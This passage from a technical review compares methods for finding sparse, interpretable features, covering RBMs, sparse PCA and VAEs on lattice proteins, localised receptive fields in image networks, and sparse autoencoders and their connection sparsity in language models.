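The comparison may also favour the RBM. Tubiana and colleagues developed the RBM approach to proteins, and they tuned the other methods to match the RBM's sparsity instead of finding each method's best setting. The simulation adds up energies over touching pairs of sites, which resembles the way an RBM assigns probabilities. The methods also date from 2019 or earlier. Better tuning might narrow the gap between 96% and 60%, but the gap is so large that tuning is unlikely to explain all of it.

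### Why compression groups unrelated sites

Tubiana and colleagues attribute sparse PCA's errors to its deterministic code. A sequence written as zeros and ones has 27 × 20 = 540 entries, and sparse PCA has to reconstruct all of them from 100 numbers. Much of the variation occurs at single sites and is unrelated to the rest of the protein, but failing to reproduce it still counts as an error. Because the model has too few features to give each entry its own, it groups sites. The groups may follow some of the correlations in the data without matching the interactions that caused them.

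Suppose two Gaussian variables have variance 1 and correlation r. A feature that adds them with weights of 1/√2 has variance 1 + r. PCA scores a feature by its variance, so a pair with a real correlation of 0.8 scores 1.8. An unrelated pair that happens to correlate at 0.01 in the sample scores 1.01, slightly more than either variable alone.

A probability model that already describes each variable separately gains only

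−½ log(1 − r²)

in log-likelihood per data point by linking them. That is 0.51 for the real pair and 0.00005 for the unrelated one. The false pair scores more than half as much as the real one in PCA, but its gain in likelihood is about 10,000 times smaller, and even a weak sparsity penalty would remove it.

An RBM works like the second model, because its fields already describe the single sites. Its map between features and sequences is also stochastic, so the hidden units change the probabilities of amino acids without having to determine each one. The hidden units, like the latent variables of the sparse VAE, can therefore ignore variation at single sites and describe only how sites vary together.

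The results for the intermediate methods fit this explanation. Replacing sparse PCA's squared error with predicted probabilities did not significantly improve the features. Adding noise to the input, which makes the map stochastic, helped somewhat, and the VAE produced very few false pairs or triplets. But the VAE kept far fewer features, so part of its accuracy may come from keeping only the strongest patterns. Comparing the eight strongest pairs from each method would help separate these explanations.

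### Correlated patterns in PCA and ICA

Without a sparsity penalty, most of the important features from PCA and independent component analysis (ICA) spread over the whole protein. ICA looks for features that are as statistically independent as possible. Sparse weights would help, but Tubiana and colleagues think the main problem is requiring features to be uncorrelated or independent.

In lattice proteins, the sites within some groups are strongly correlated with each other and more weakly correlated with sites in other groups. For example, two of the RBM's hidden units represent charge patterns that usually occur together, although a few sequences have only one of them. As with the four test scores, PCA mixes such patterns because its components must be uncorrelated. The first principal component of the lattice proteins is roughly the sum of these two patterns. ICA cannot separate them either,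 because they are not independent.

Other fields have the same problem. *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets* reports that PCA found the right number of factors in synthetic data, but that its factors matched the true ones much less closely than those from a Bayesian method that does not require perpendicular weights. Dropping that requirement does not always separate the true factors. According to *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data*, matrix factorisation often merges groups of genes that are active in similar cells, because few cells contain the information needed to tell them apart.

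PCA and ICA did find one localised feature, which used only site 24. Nearly every sequence has one of two amino acids there, and which one it has is unrelated to the rest of the protein. The feature is real and easy to name, but it doesn't show how sites interact. The RBM models such variation with its fields and never produced a feature like this.

### Disconnected factors in variational autoencoders

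Only about 20 of the VAE's 100 factors stayed connected to the protein. This is a common problem with VAEs, known as posterior collapse, and it comes from the way they are trained. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and subtracts a cost for each factor, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the factor's inferred distribution is from a standard Gaussian. For a factor with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cost is

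½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every data point, but the factor is then pure noise. If σ is 0.5 and μ² averages 0.75, the penalty averages 0.69 per data point, and keeping the factor improves the overall objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes how this trade-off pushes factors with a weak signal towards σ = 1, while those with a strong signal stay active.

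*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a factor tends to stay disconnected. Noise from an unused factor would worsen the reconstruction, so the decoder, the network that rebuilds the data, learns to give that factor zero weight. The factor then has no effect on any data point, even those where it might have been useful.

Tubiana and colleagues tried adding factors and changing the training algorithm, but neither increased the number of connected factors. They suspect the cause is the VAE's prior, which treats the factors as independent Gaussians. The values inferred from the lattice proteins were correlated and clearly non-Gaussian, which raises the KL term in the loss. An RBM does not impose a fixed distribution on its hidden units. The VAE's generated sequences also folded less reliably and were less varied than the RBM's.

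The figure of 20 may not hold for other VAEs. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) argues that collapse depends on both the structure of the data and the model's settings. Disconnecting factors can also be correct, as it was when the sparse VAE of Moran and colleagues switched off its surplus factors. On lattice proteins, though, the RBM's results suggest that the VAE missed real contacts.

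### Shuffled sequences

Even a method with sparse weights can fit chance correlations. To measure this, Tubiana and colleagues shuffled the amino acids at each site independently across sequences. This preserves how often each amino acid appears at each site but destroys the correlations between sites. With unlimited data, a model trained on shuffled sequences should have only disconnected features or weak single-site ones. The team trained each model five times on the original data and on shuffled data, then compared the features' importance, measured by their variance or the size of their weights.

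Only a few of the PCA and ICA features from the real data stood out from those obtained after shuffling. Sparse PCA and the weight-sparse autoencoder did slightly better. For the RBM and the VAE, the features from real and shuffled data were clearly separate. The RBM showed this separation even without a sparsity penalty, so its resistance to noise did not come from sparse weights.

Tubiana and colleagues conclude that PCA greatly underestimates the number of modules in a protein. The test supports the narrower claim that the RBM and the VAE find more features above the level of sampling noise than PCA does. It does not show that the same features appear in every run, or that each one can be removed without affecting the others.

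Agreement between runs is also useful evidence that a method has found the true features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on synthetic data and found a correlation of 0.90 between how well separate runs agreed on the features and how well they recovered the true ones. Park and colleagues ran sparse PCA twice, from different starting values, on gene data from people with and without autism. The two solutions each explained 36.6% of the variance but shared only 28% of their non-zero weights.

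### Limiting activity instead of weights

Sparse dictionaries have sparse activations but not sparse weights. Tubiana and colleagues set the penalty so that about ten features were active per sequence, similar to the RBM. Like PCA and ICA, the dictionary produced features that used a single site. The table above covers only methods with sparse weights, so it omits the dictionary.

The two kinds of sparsity also make different assumptions about the data. Moran and colleagues tested variational sparse coding, a VAE that makes the factors themselves sparse, on data where each factor affected few variables but was not sparse across data points. It recovered the true factors less well than an ordinary VAE, which they attributed to the mismatch between the model's assumption and the data.

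Limiting feature activity can fail to recover the true features even when only a few are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built 100-dimensional data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at once, and trained four types of SAE on these data. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each data point, recovered 43%.

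Choi and colleagues changed how the model infers its features. An SAE normally computes all of them in one pass through an encoder, but their method solves a separate optimisation problem for each data point. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, including those where standard SAEs did badly.

Their method is deterministic, so finding true features does not always require a stochastic map. But their data were exact sums of the true features, with no unrelated variation, so a model could reconstruct the data perfectly and still find the right features. Tubiana and colleagues' argument against deterministic codes applies to data with a lot of variation at single sites, such as lattice proteins.

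### Newer tests of sparse PCA and VAEs

Park and colleagues (2023) tested sparse PCA methods on 1,800 simulated data sets, each with two true components, and gave each method the correct number of zeros. When the writing weights were sparse and there was no noise, the methods placed every zero correctly. When only the reading weights were sparse, they misplaced many zeros even without noise. The median similarity between the estimated and true components was still above 0.9 in most conditions. Different sets of weights can produce nearly the same component, so a component can be accurate while the list of inputs it appears to use is wrong.

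Lu and colleagues tested whether VAEs and SAEs use the right number of features. Their data lay on three flat, four-dimensional surfaces in a 40-dimensional space, so an ideal model would need four features for any data point. Three types of SAE used between 7 and 11. An ordinary VAE used 13 on each surface, close to the 12 needed for all three together, as expected if the same features stay active for every data point. Their version of the VAE multiplies each feature by 1 − σ, which turns off a noisy feature for one data point while leaving it available for others. It used five features on one surface and four on each of the other two. All the models had very small reconstruction errors, so comparing those errors could not have identified which model used the right number of features.

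Neither benchmark includes an RBM, and counting active features does not show whether each one is correct. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs, scores reconstruction separately from how well the learned features match the true ones. It also measures how many learned features match different true ones. This check would be useful for the RBM's 47 features on 28 contacts.

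## Localised features that appear without a sparsity penalty

A neuron in the visual cortex responds to light from only a small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. For an artificial network trained on images, the term usually means a hidden unit's weights on the pixels, laid out as a picture. A receptive field is local if its large weights are close together. This is a stricter condition than having few large weights. The participation number can't measure locality because it doesn't depend on where the inputs are.

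Most of the localised features described so far came from methods that restrict the weights. A strong enough penalty makes weights sparse on almost any data, so the result partly reflects the analyst's choice of penalty. If a network learns localised features without a penalty, they must come from the data, the task or the training process, and studying them may help us understand these influences.

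### What a penalty contributes

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, obtained local fields with a penalty on the weights. At each training step, his method, β-LASSO, moves every weight towards zero, as the lasso does, then deletes any weight smaller than a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it raised the accuracy of a fully connected network from 78.6% to 85.2%, and the first-layer weights became sparse and local. Without the penalty, the same network learned dense weights, although the weights for neighbouring pixels were similar.

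β-LASSO treats all pixels alike, and rearranging the pixels in the same way in every image does not change its accuracy. The penalty therefore explains why the weights were sparse, but not why the remaining ones were close together. That must have come from the photographs.

The result is similar for sound. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), a network trained on audio without a sparsity penalty kept its weights spread across the frequency channels. Adding the penalty concentrated each neuron's weights in a limited band, mostly at frequencies where the recordings had a lot of activity.

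### Synthetic images with sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt showed that some data can produce local fields without a penalty. They used two classes of 28 × 28 images that differ in how far the correlations between pixels extend, about 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other. To make each image, they generated smooth Gaussian noise and passed each pixel through a function that levels off at high and low values. If the input is strong enough, most pixels end up near one of two values, which creates patches with sharp edges. The statistics are the same at every position in the image.

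The network classified more than 98% of images correctly, and it could not have done so by memorising them because it was trained on new images at every step. Half of its neurons developed local fields and detected the longer correlations, while the wave-like neurons detected the shorter ones. In a larger network, the centres of the local fields were spread over the whole image.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariances as the originals. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, but every neuron's field became wave-like. Since the covariances were the same, the local fields must have depended on some other property of the original images.

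### Why covariances cannot single out a place

Suppose four pixels form a ring. Each has variance 1, and the covariance between two pixels depends only on the distance between them. One hidden unit has weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has weights (1, 1, 1, −1)/2. The first uses one pixel and the second uses all four, but both weighted sums have variance 1 whatever the covariances are. This is because the covariance terms cancel in the variance of the second sum.

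If the pixels are Gaussian, the two sums have the same distribution, so training can't favour the localised weights based on a unit's output. But if each pixel is independently +1 or −1, the first sum has a kurtosis of 1 and the second a kurtosis of 2.5, so training can distinguish them.

The same holds for larger images. Any set of weights is a sum of waves. When the statistics are the same everywhere, the variance of a unit's input depends on the strength of each wave but not on how the waves line up. A local field needs many waves that line up to reinforce one another in one place and cancel elsewhere, and covariances contain no information about this alignment. Ingrosso and Goldt also showed, for a simplified neuron, that training on Gaussian inputs leaves only a few waves, which extend across the whole image.

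Information about alignment first appears, for these images, in the fourth-order cumulant. For four pixels it is the average of their product minus the part that their covariances explain:

ΔT_ijkl = ⟨x_i x_j x_k x_l⟩ − C_ij C_kl − C_ik C_jl − C_il C_jk.

It is zero for Gaussian data. For one class of images, the simplified neuron's weights change on average as

dw_i/dt = a Σ_j C_ij w_j + c Σ_jkl ΔT_ijkl w_j w_k w_l,

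where a and c depend on the state of the neuron. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the second term, the weights never localised, however sharp the edges were. They also broke the cumulant down into component patterns, much as PCA does with a covariance matrix. For images with sharp edges, the main patterns were themselves local, and when the researchers changed the correlation length, the width of the learned field followed the width of the leading pattern.

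### A condition on the inputs

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* works out which non-Gaussian inputs produce local fields. It analyses a single ReLU neuron that learns to output 1 for the class with longer correlations and 0 for the other. The theory assumes that distant pixels are nearly independent, that the statistics are the same at every position, and that an image and its negative are equally likely. With further approximations, the weights early in training follow

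(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

where τ is the learning rate and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. Multiplying w by Σ₁ replaces each weight with a weighted sum over its neighbourhood. The function φ then determines how strongly each neighbourhood grows, and the last term keeps the weights from growing without limit.

If the pixels have variance 1 and kurtosis κ, then for small a

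φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) [a + (3 − κ)a³/6].

For Gaussian pixels, φ is proportional to a, so raising a from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the growth term. For pixels that are always +1 or −1, the same change multiplies it by about 2.4, so a neighbourhood with slightly larger weights outgrows the others until only one peak remains. When κ is well above 3, φ grows less than proportionally, which limits the growth of the largest weights and leaves a wave.

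Simulations agreed with this rule. Across 30 random starting points, the neuron localised when the pixels' excess kurtosis was clearly negative and did not when it was clearly positive. In 28 separate runs, the equation predicted the peak's exact position in 26 and was far off in the other two. Because no position is special in the data, the starting weights determine where the peak forms. A localised feature can therefore reflect a real property of the data even though its location is arbitrary.

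The rule has limits. Near κ = 3, the kurtosis alone does not determine the outcome, because φ can grow faster than proportionally over one range and slower over another. The equation also becomes inaccurate once a few weights dominate, because it treats the neuron's input as a sum of many small contributions. In a network with ten hidden neurons and trainable output weights, some neurons stayed wave-like even though the pixels had an excess kurtosis of −1.17.

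Some non-Gaussian data also fails to produce local fields. In an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate Student-t, the contours of equal probability are ellipses. The distribution of a weighted sum depends on the weights only through its variance, as it does for Gaussian data, so the argument about the ring of pixels applies again. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* proves, under a mild condition on the covariances, that the single neuron learns a wave from such data. Simulations with three elliptical distributions confirmed this, including one so heavy-tailed that its kurtosis was infinite.

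The sign of the excess kurtosis also matters only for some methods. ICA found local features in synthetic data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, for which the theory predicts that the neuron would not find any. ICA looks for any departure from a Gaussian distribution, whether the kurtosis is high or low.

### Local fields uncovered by pruning

Neyshabur's network had dense weights after ordinary training on real photographs. Pruning can uncover local fields in such a network without a penalty in the training objective. In iterative magnitude pruning, researchers train a network, delete the smallest 30% of its remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and repeat. After ten rounds, 2.8% of the weights remain. Because this procedure sets how sparse the network becomes, the informative result is which weights remain.

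Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, pruned a fully connected network trained on 1.3 million photographs, each reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. In the first layer, the units with the most surviving connections were linked to compact patches of pixels, often arranged in vertical or horizontal lines. Pruning 99% of the weights raised accuracy on the 1,000-category task from under 9% to over 12%.

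Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, measured how local the connections that survived pruning were. For each hidden unit, they recorded the horizontal and vertical distances between every pair of connected pixels. They fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to the counts and used its width as the measure, so a smaller width means a more local field. Pruning the same number of weights at random did not produce local fields. Removing the weights with the smallest magnitudes all at once did, but the fields were noisier and wider than with repeated pruning.

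To test whether non-Gaussian statistics were necessary, Redman and colleagues replaced the photographs with Gaussian images meant to have the same means and covariances. Pruning then left scattered connections with no visible structure. This result agrees with Ingrosso and Goldt's control but is weaker evidence. Redman and colleagues estimated the covariances separately for each category and colour, from about 100 images each. A hundred images can vary in at most 99 independent directions, while each colour channel has 1,024 pixels, so the estimates were probably poor. They also did not measure accuracy on the Gaussian images, so the network may have learned less from them.

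Redman and colleagues suggest that pruning and non-Gaussian statistics reinforce each other. For each weight, they calculated how deleting it would change the kurtosis of its unit's input. On average, deleting the weights removed in a given round would make that input less Gaussian at that point, while deleting the weights that survived until later rounds would make it more Gaussian. For example, deleting the weights removed in round eight would have made the input more Gaussian until round seven was complete, and less Gaussian only after that. Redman and colleagues take this as evidence that pruning makes the inputs as non-Gaussian as possible. But they tested one weight at a time, while an early round removes hundreds of thousands together, so the evidence better supports the weaker claim that pruning makes the inputs less Gaussian.

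Redman and colleagues found that the inputs to hidden units in these pruned networks had a kurtosis above 3, which they contrast with the theory's requirement of a kurtosis below 3. Their result does not directly contradict the theory, because they measured weighted sums of many pixels and the requirement applies to individual pixels. However, the evidence for the theory's requirement comes only from synthetic data.

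### The role of the task

The same photographs can produce local fields or not, depending on what the network has to learn. Pellegrini and Biroli merged the 1,000 categories into ten meaningful groups, such as dogs and devices, and separately into ten arbitrary groups. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful groups and 13% on the arbitrary ones, where guessing would give 10%. Pruning uncovered local fields only for the meaningful groups. With the original categories, the local fields also disappeared when the researchers trained the network on a small enough fraction of the photographs. A lack of local fields may therefore mean only that the network did not learn the task well.

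Localised features can also result from the task alone. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, studied Gaussian inputs whose labels came from a "teacher" network with a small window. A "student" network with a larger window still recovered the teacher, which requires the student's weights outside the smaller window to vanish. It needed on the order of D log D examples, where D is the number of variables at each position, compared with D for a student whose window was the right size. So non-Gaussian inputs are not necessary when the correct answer depends on small windows. This was not the case in Ingrosso and Goldt's task, where the two classes differed only in the range of their correlations.

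### Inputs without neighbours

All these results depend on some form of local structure. The pixels can be in any order, as long as it is the same for every image, because a fully connected network would learn the same weights, rearranged to match. The theory relies on each pixel depending strongly on a few others and hardly at all on the rest, and on every pixel playing the same statistical role. Genes and questionnaire answers may form related groups, but there is no reason to expect each gene or question to play the same role. The coordinates inside a language model have no natural neighbours. The image results are therefore weak evidence that localised features would appear in such data without a sparsity penalty.

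This difference may help explain why restricted Boltzmann machines trained without a sparsity penalty learned local pen strokes from handwritten digits but dense weights from lattice proteins. However, the two models also used different types of hidden unit.

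## Sparse autoencoders in language models: few active features, many connections

The inputs to a hidden feature in a language model are mostly other hidden features. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its results back to it. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. We can count the earlier features that a later one depends on only if we can identify them, and features usually do not correspond to individual numbers in the residual stream.

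### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If two are active with strength 1, measuring along either of their directions gives only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at a time.

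A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from the model's activations. For one token with activations h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder weights W_enc are reading weights, and z lists the values of the features. The function σ sets most of these values to zero and keeps the rest positive. The decoder weights W_dec are writing weights, which rebuild the activations as a sum of feature directions. Training minimises

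‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ z_i,

where α is the strength of the sparsity penalty. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a direct limit. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature values for each token, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit on average over a batch of tokens. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and allowed between 80 and 320 active features per token.

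A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it as a wide, sparsely active approximation of the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) pools the features of all layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so some layers can have more active features than others. All of these designs limit the number of active features but not the number of connections.

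### Why the connections stay dense

The SAE's loss depends on its weights only through the feature values and the reconstruction. As with two layers that have no non-linear step between them, we can rotate the activations and adjust the weights to match without changing the loss, however many weights become non-zero.

The loss also has no term for features in other layers, because researchers usually train each SAE on a single layer. The limit on active features does reduce the number of connections that matter for any one token, since an inactive feature contributes nothing. With 32 active features in each of two layers, that number is at most 32 × 32 = 1,024. But other tokens activate other features, and two layers with 32,000 features each have about a billion possible connections.

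We can calculate the direct connections from the weights. If an earlier feature j has the value z_j, it adds z_j d_j to the residual stream, where d_j is the feature's column of the decoder. A later feature i measures the stream along e_i, its row of the encoder, so it receives (e_i · d_j) z_j. The number e_i · d_j is a virtual weight, and the matrix of all virtual weights is

V = W_enc(later) × W_dec(earlier).

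*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this calculation leaves out the later feature's activation threshold. It gives how much the earlier feature contributes to a later feature that is already active, but does not show that the earlier feature activates it. A virtual weight also omits effects that pass through attention or intermediate features.

Superposition makes V dense even when the computation is simple. Take the three features that share two dimensions, and suppose that each of three later features should copy one of them. The virtual weights are

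V = [[1, −0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1, −0.5], [−0.5, −0.5, 1]].

All nine are non-zero, although the computation needs only three. The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose 4,096 features are sent in random directions through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and each is the only input that one later feature needs. An unintended virtual weight is typically about 1/16 of the intended one. But each later feature has 4,095 unintended weights, and their squares add up to about 16 times the square of the intended weight. Its participation number is then about 240.

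### Penalising the connections

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, added the missing term to the loss. They argue that interpretable variables are not enough to make a computation understandable, in the same way that a Python function with 32,000 arguments would be nearly impossible to reason about even if every argument had a clear name. Their method trains one SAE on an MLP's input x and another on its output y, and minimises

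MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|.

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. J is the Jacobian, whose entry J_ij measures how fast output feature i changes with input feature j. Both SAEs use the TopK rule, so at most k² entries are non-zero for a given token. This sparsity makes the method practical, because a full Jacobian for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries. Training the pair took 72 minutes on the smallest model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. With λ = 0, the method reduces to two separate SAEs.

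Farnik and colleagues tested it on three models with 70 to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. On the largest, a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 gave far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary SAEs, and only slightly worse predictions when the reconstructions replaced the model's activations. In an automated test, the features scored about as interpretable as ordinary ones. Stronger penalties made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't explain why.

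A derivative describes only small changes, so a connection with a near-zero Jacobian entry could still matter for large changes. To check this, Farnik and colleagues lowered input features by 1, a big change for features whose median value is 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change in the output feature almost exactly. They then repeated the analysis on transformers with random weights. The Jacobians of the trained models were much sparser, and the penalty affected them more, so sparse connections seem to reflect something the models learned.

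The penalty applies to one token at a time, so a low penalty doesn't mean that an output feature depends on few input features overall. An output feature that depends on three input features in each context has a low penalty, even if those three differ in every context and add up to hundreds. The Jacobian entries of active features are also never exactly zero, so the number of connections depends on the threshold for counting them.

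A later project on Pythia-70m, still at an early stage, avoids both problems. It trains a cross-layer transcoder together with SAEs for the attention outputs, and learns a mask that multiplies each virtual weight by 0 or 1. Two features are therefore connected either for every token or for none, which is weight sparsity in the strict sense. The resulting network can nearly replace the original model, but it still uses the original's attention patterns, so it does not explain how the model computes those patterns.

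Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections per feature rose. It remained high even with every connection, because errors in early layers carry over into later ones. Many features also died, meaning they were never active on about a million test tokens. A similar number died in ordinary dictionaries trained in the same way, so the mask was probably not the main cause. Somewhat more were dead, however, when the network used only the unmasked connections. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that up to 90% of an SAE's features can die without countermeasures, but that only 7% died in one TopK SAE with 16 million features.

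With about 100 connections per feature, many features were readable. One responded to capitalised words after "of", but another showed no discernible pattern. The project's developer expected interpretability to improve clearly only below about 20 connections, and doubted that these features were much more informative than those of an ordinary SAE with its largest virtual weights.

### One "animal" feature or fifty

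The same project ran into feature splitting, where an SAE learns many specific features in place of a general one. If a later feature depends on whether the text is about an animal, one connection from an "animal" feature would be enough. But the SAE may have learned "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and so on instead, and the later feature then needs a connection from each.

Activation sparsity can work against weight sparsity, because limiting the number of active features can increase the number of connections between features. Suppose the activations for any animal combine a shared "animal" direction with a direction for the species. If each direction has its own feature, two features are active for every animal. If each species instead has a single feature that includes the shared direction, only one is active, so a tight limit favors this arrangement. With 50 species, though, a later feature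 that responds to all animals then needs 50 connections instead of one.

Researchers can group the split features by hand and treat them as a single "animal" node. They can also train nested SAEs, which favour general features by requiring a small set of features to reconstruct the activations on its own. A harder problem is that the model may use the general direction in some computations and the specific ones in others. An SAE that contained "animal" alongside a full "elephant" feature would add the shared direction twice and reconstruct the activations badly.

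### Removing interference after training

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to find out which of a fixed model's virtual weights matter. They define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then wrote out every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

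In one example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone reading the weights would see a strong connection that can only make predictions worse. The model still gets the word right, because "E" is the only continuation that gets fairly high scores from the direct, attention and MLP paths alike.

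To tell such weights apart from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured two things. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove a weight, and it is negative for a harmful weight. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that feeds directly into the score of a possible next token, it is

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

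where s is the value of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008 when its source has the value 1. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.08, or 10,000 times as much. This is why the weight towards "utions" can be large and yet do almost nothing.

Large weights can also cancel each other. The largest positive weights into a feature for line breaks came from the token's position in the text, but position also reached the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect. Together the two added a roughly constant offset, so the feature depended on position much less than its largest weights suggest. The most effective weights showed that attention detected surrounding code, while negative weights stopped the feature from responding to other kinds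 of white space.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token a probability about 1% lower on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by about 0.07 nats. This worked far better than removing the smallest weights, so the size of a virtual weight is a poor guide to its importance.

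But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. When the researchers kept only 1%, close to the original number, performance suffered badly. Nearly half of a random sample of weights (47.6%) had positive average helpfulness. That figure overstates how many weights matter, since a weight with no real effect will often come out slightly positive by chance, but tens of percent were helpful beyond sampling error. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total benefit. Even these would number about 8 million, and removing many weights together could have effects that testing them one at a time does not predict.

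Turner and colleagues conclude that better ways of ranking the weights will not make this model sparse, and that researchers need better features. For instance, if the model handles languages or parts of speech as groups, features for those groups might need far fewer connections than features for individual tokens. Farnik and colleagues train features to need fewer connections, while Gao and colleagues change the model itself by training weight-sparse transformers. Turner and colleagues' result may also be specific to the tiny model they studied, whose residual stream is narrow for the size of its vocabulary.

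### Comparisons with random features

So far we have assumed that the SAE's features are real parts of the model. If they are not, a short list of connections between them explains little. Evidence that they are real usually comes from testing whether people or language models can describe them and whether they help predict or change the model's behaviour.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied SAEs to transformers that had never been trained. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models in an automated test, where one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature is active. A random transformer still receives real text, so its activations reflect patterns in the text, and an SAE can find these patterns without finding anything the model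 has learned. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, SAE researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated test. The Jacobian results are more favourable to SAEs, since the sparsity of connections did distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. One baseline fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains everything else. Another fixes the encoder, so each feature's response to the text is random apart from its threshold. A "soft-frozen" baseline lets the decoder's directions move during training but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for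 trained SAEs and 0.5 for guessing. The table shows three other tests for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Trained SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. A different baseline does best on each test, and each comes close to the trained SAE.

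Features in the soft-frozen decoder can still move a long way from their random starting directions towards something meaningful. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of closely matching a given true feature, but partial matches may be enough for these tests. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the perpendicular component to 0.31, causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64. This is stronger evidence than the 0.8 result that the tests do not require learned directions.

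Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs, which is a slight overstatement. Across three layers from two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The frozen encoder also gave far fewer readable features, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. A safer conclusion is that high scores on these tests are weak evidence for any individual feature. The researchers call their work a critique of how SAEs are evaluated rather than a verdict against SAEs.

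Their synthetic data provide more direct evidence, because the true features are known. The three SAE types that recovered only 7–9% of the features did no better when all features were equally common. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, explained 67% of the variance while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, the TopK SAE, recovered 99.9% of them. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of the TopK SAE again came close to the trained one.

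Some SAE researchers share the concern about the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. He found that two of its measures were too unreliable to use, and that the others were noisier and worse at distinguishing between SAEs than researchers had assumed. If a test can barely distinguish a good SAE from a poor one, a tie with a random baseline may be due more to the test than to the SAE.

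### Do the same features come back?

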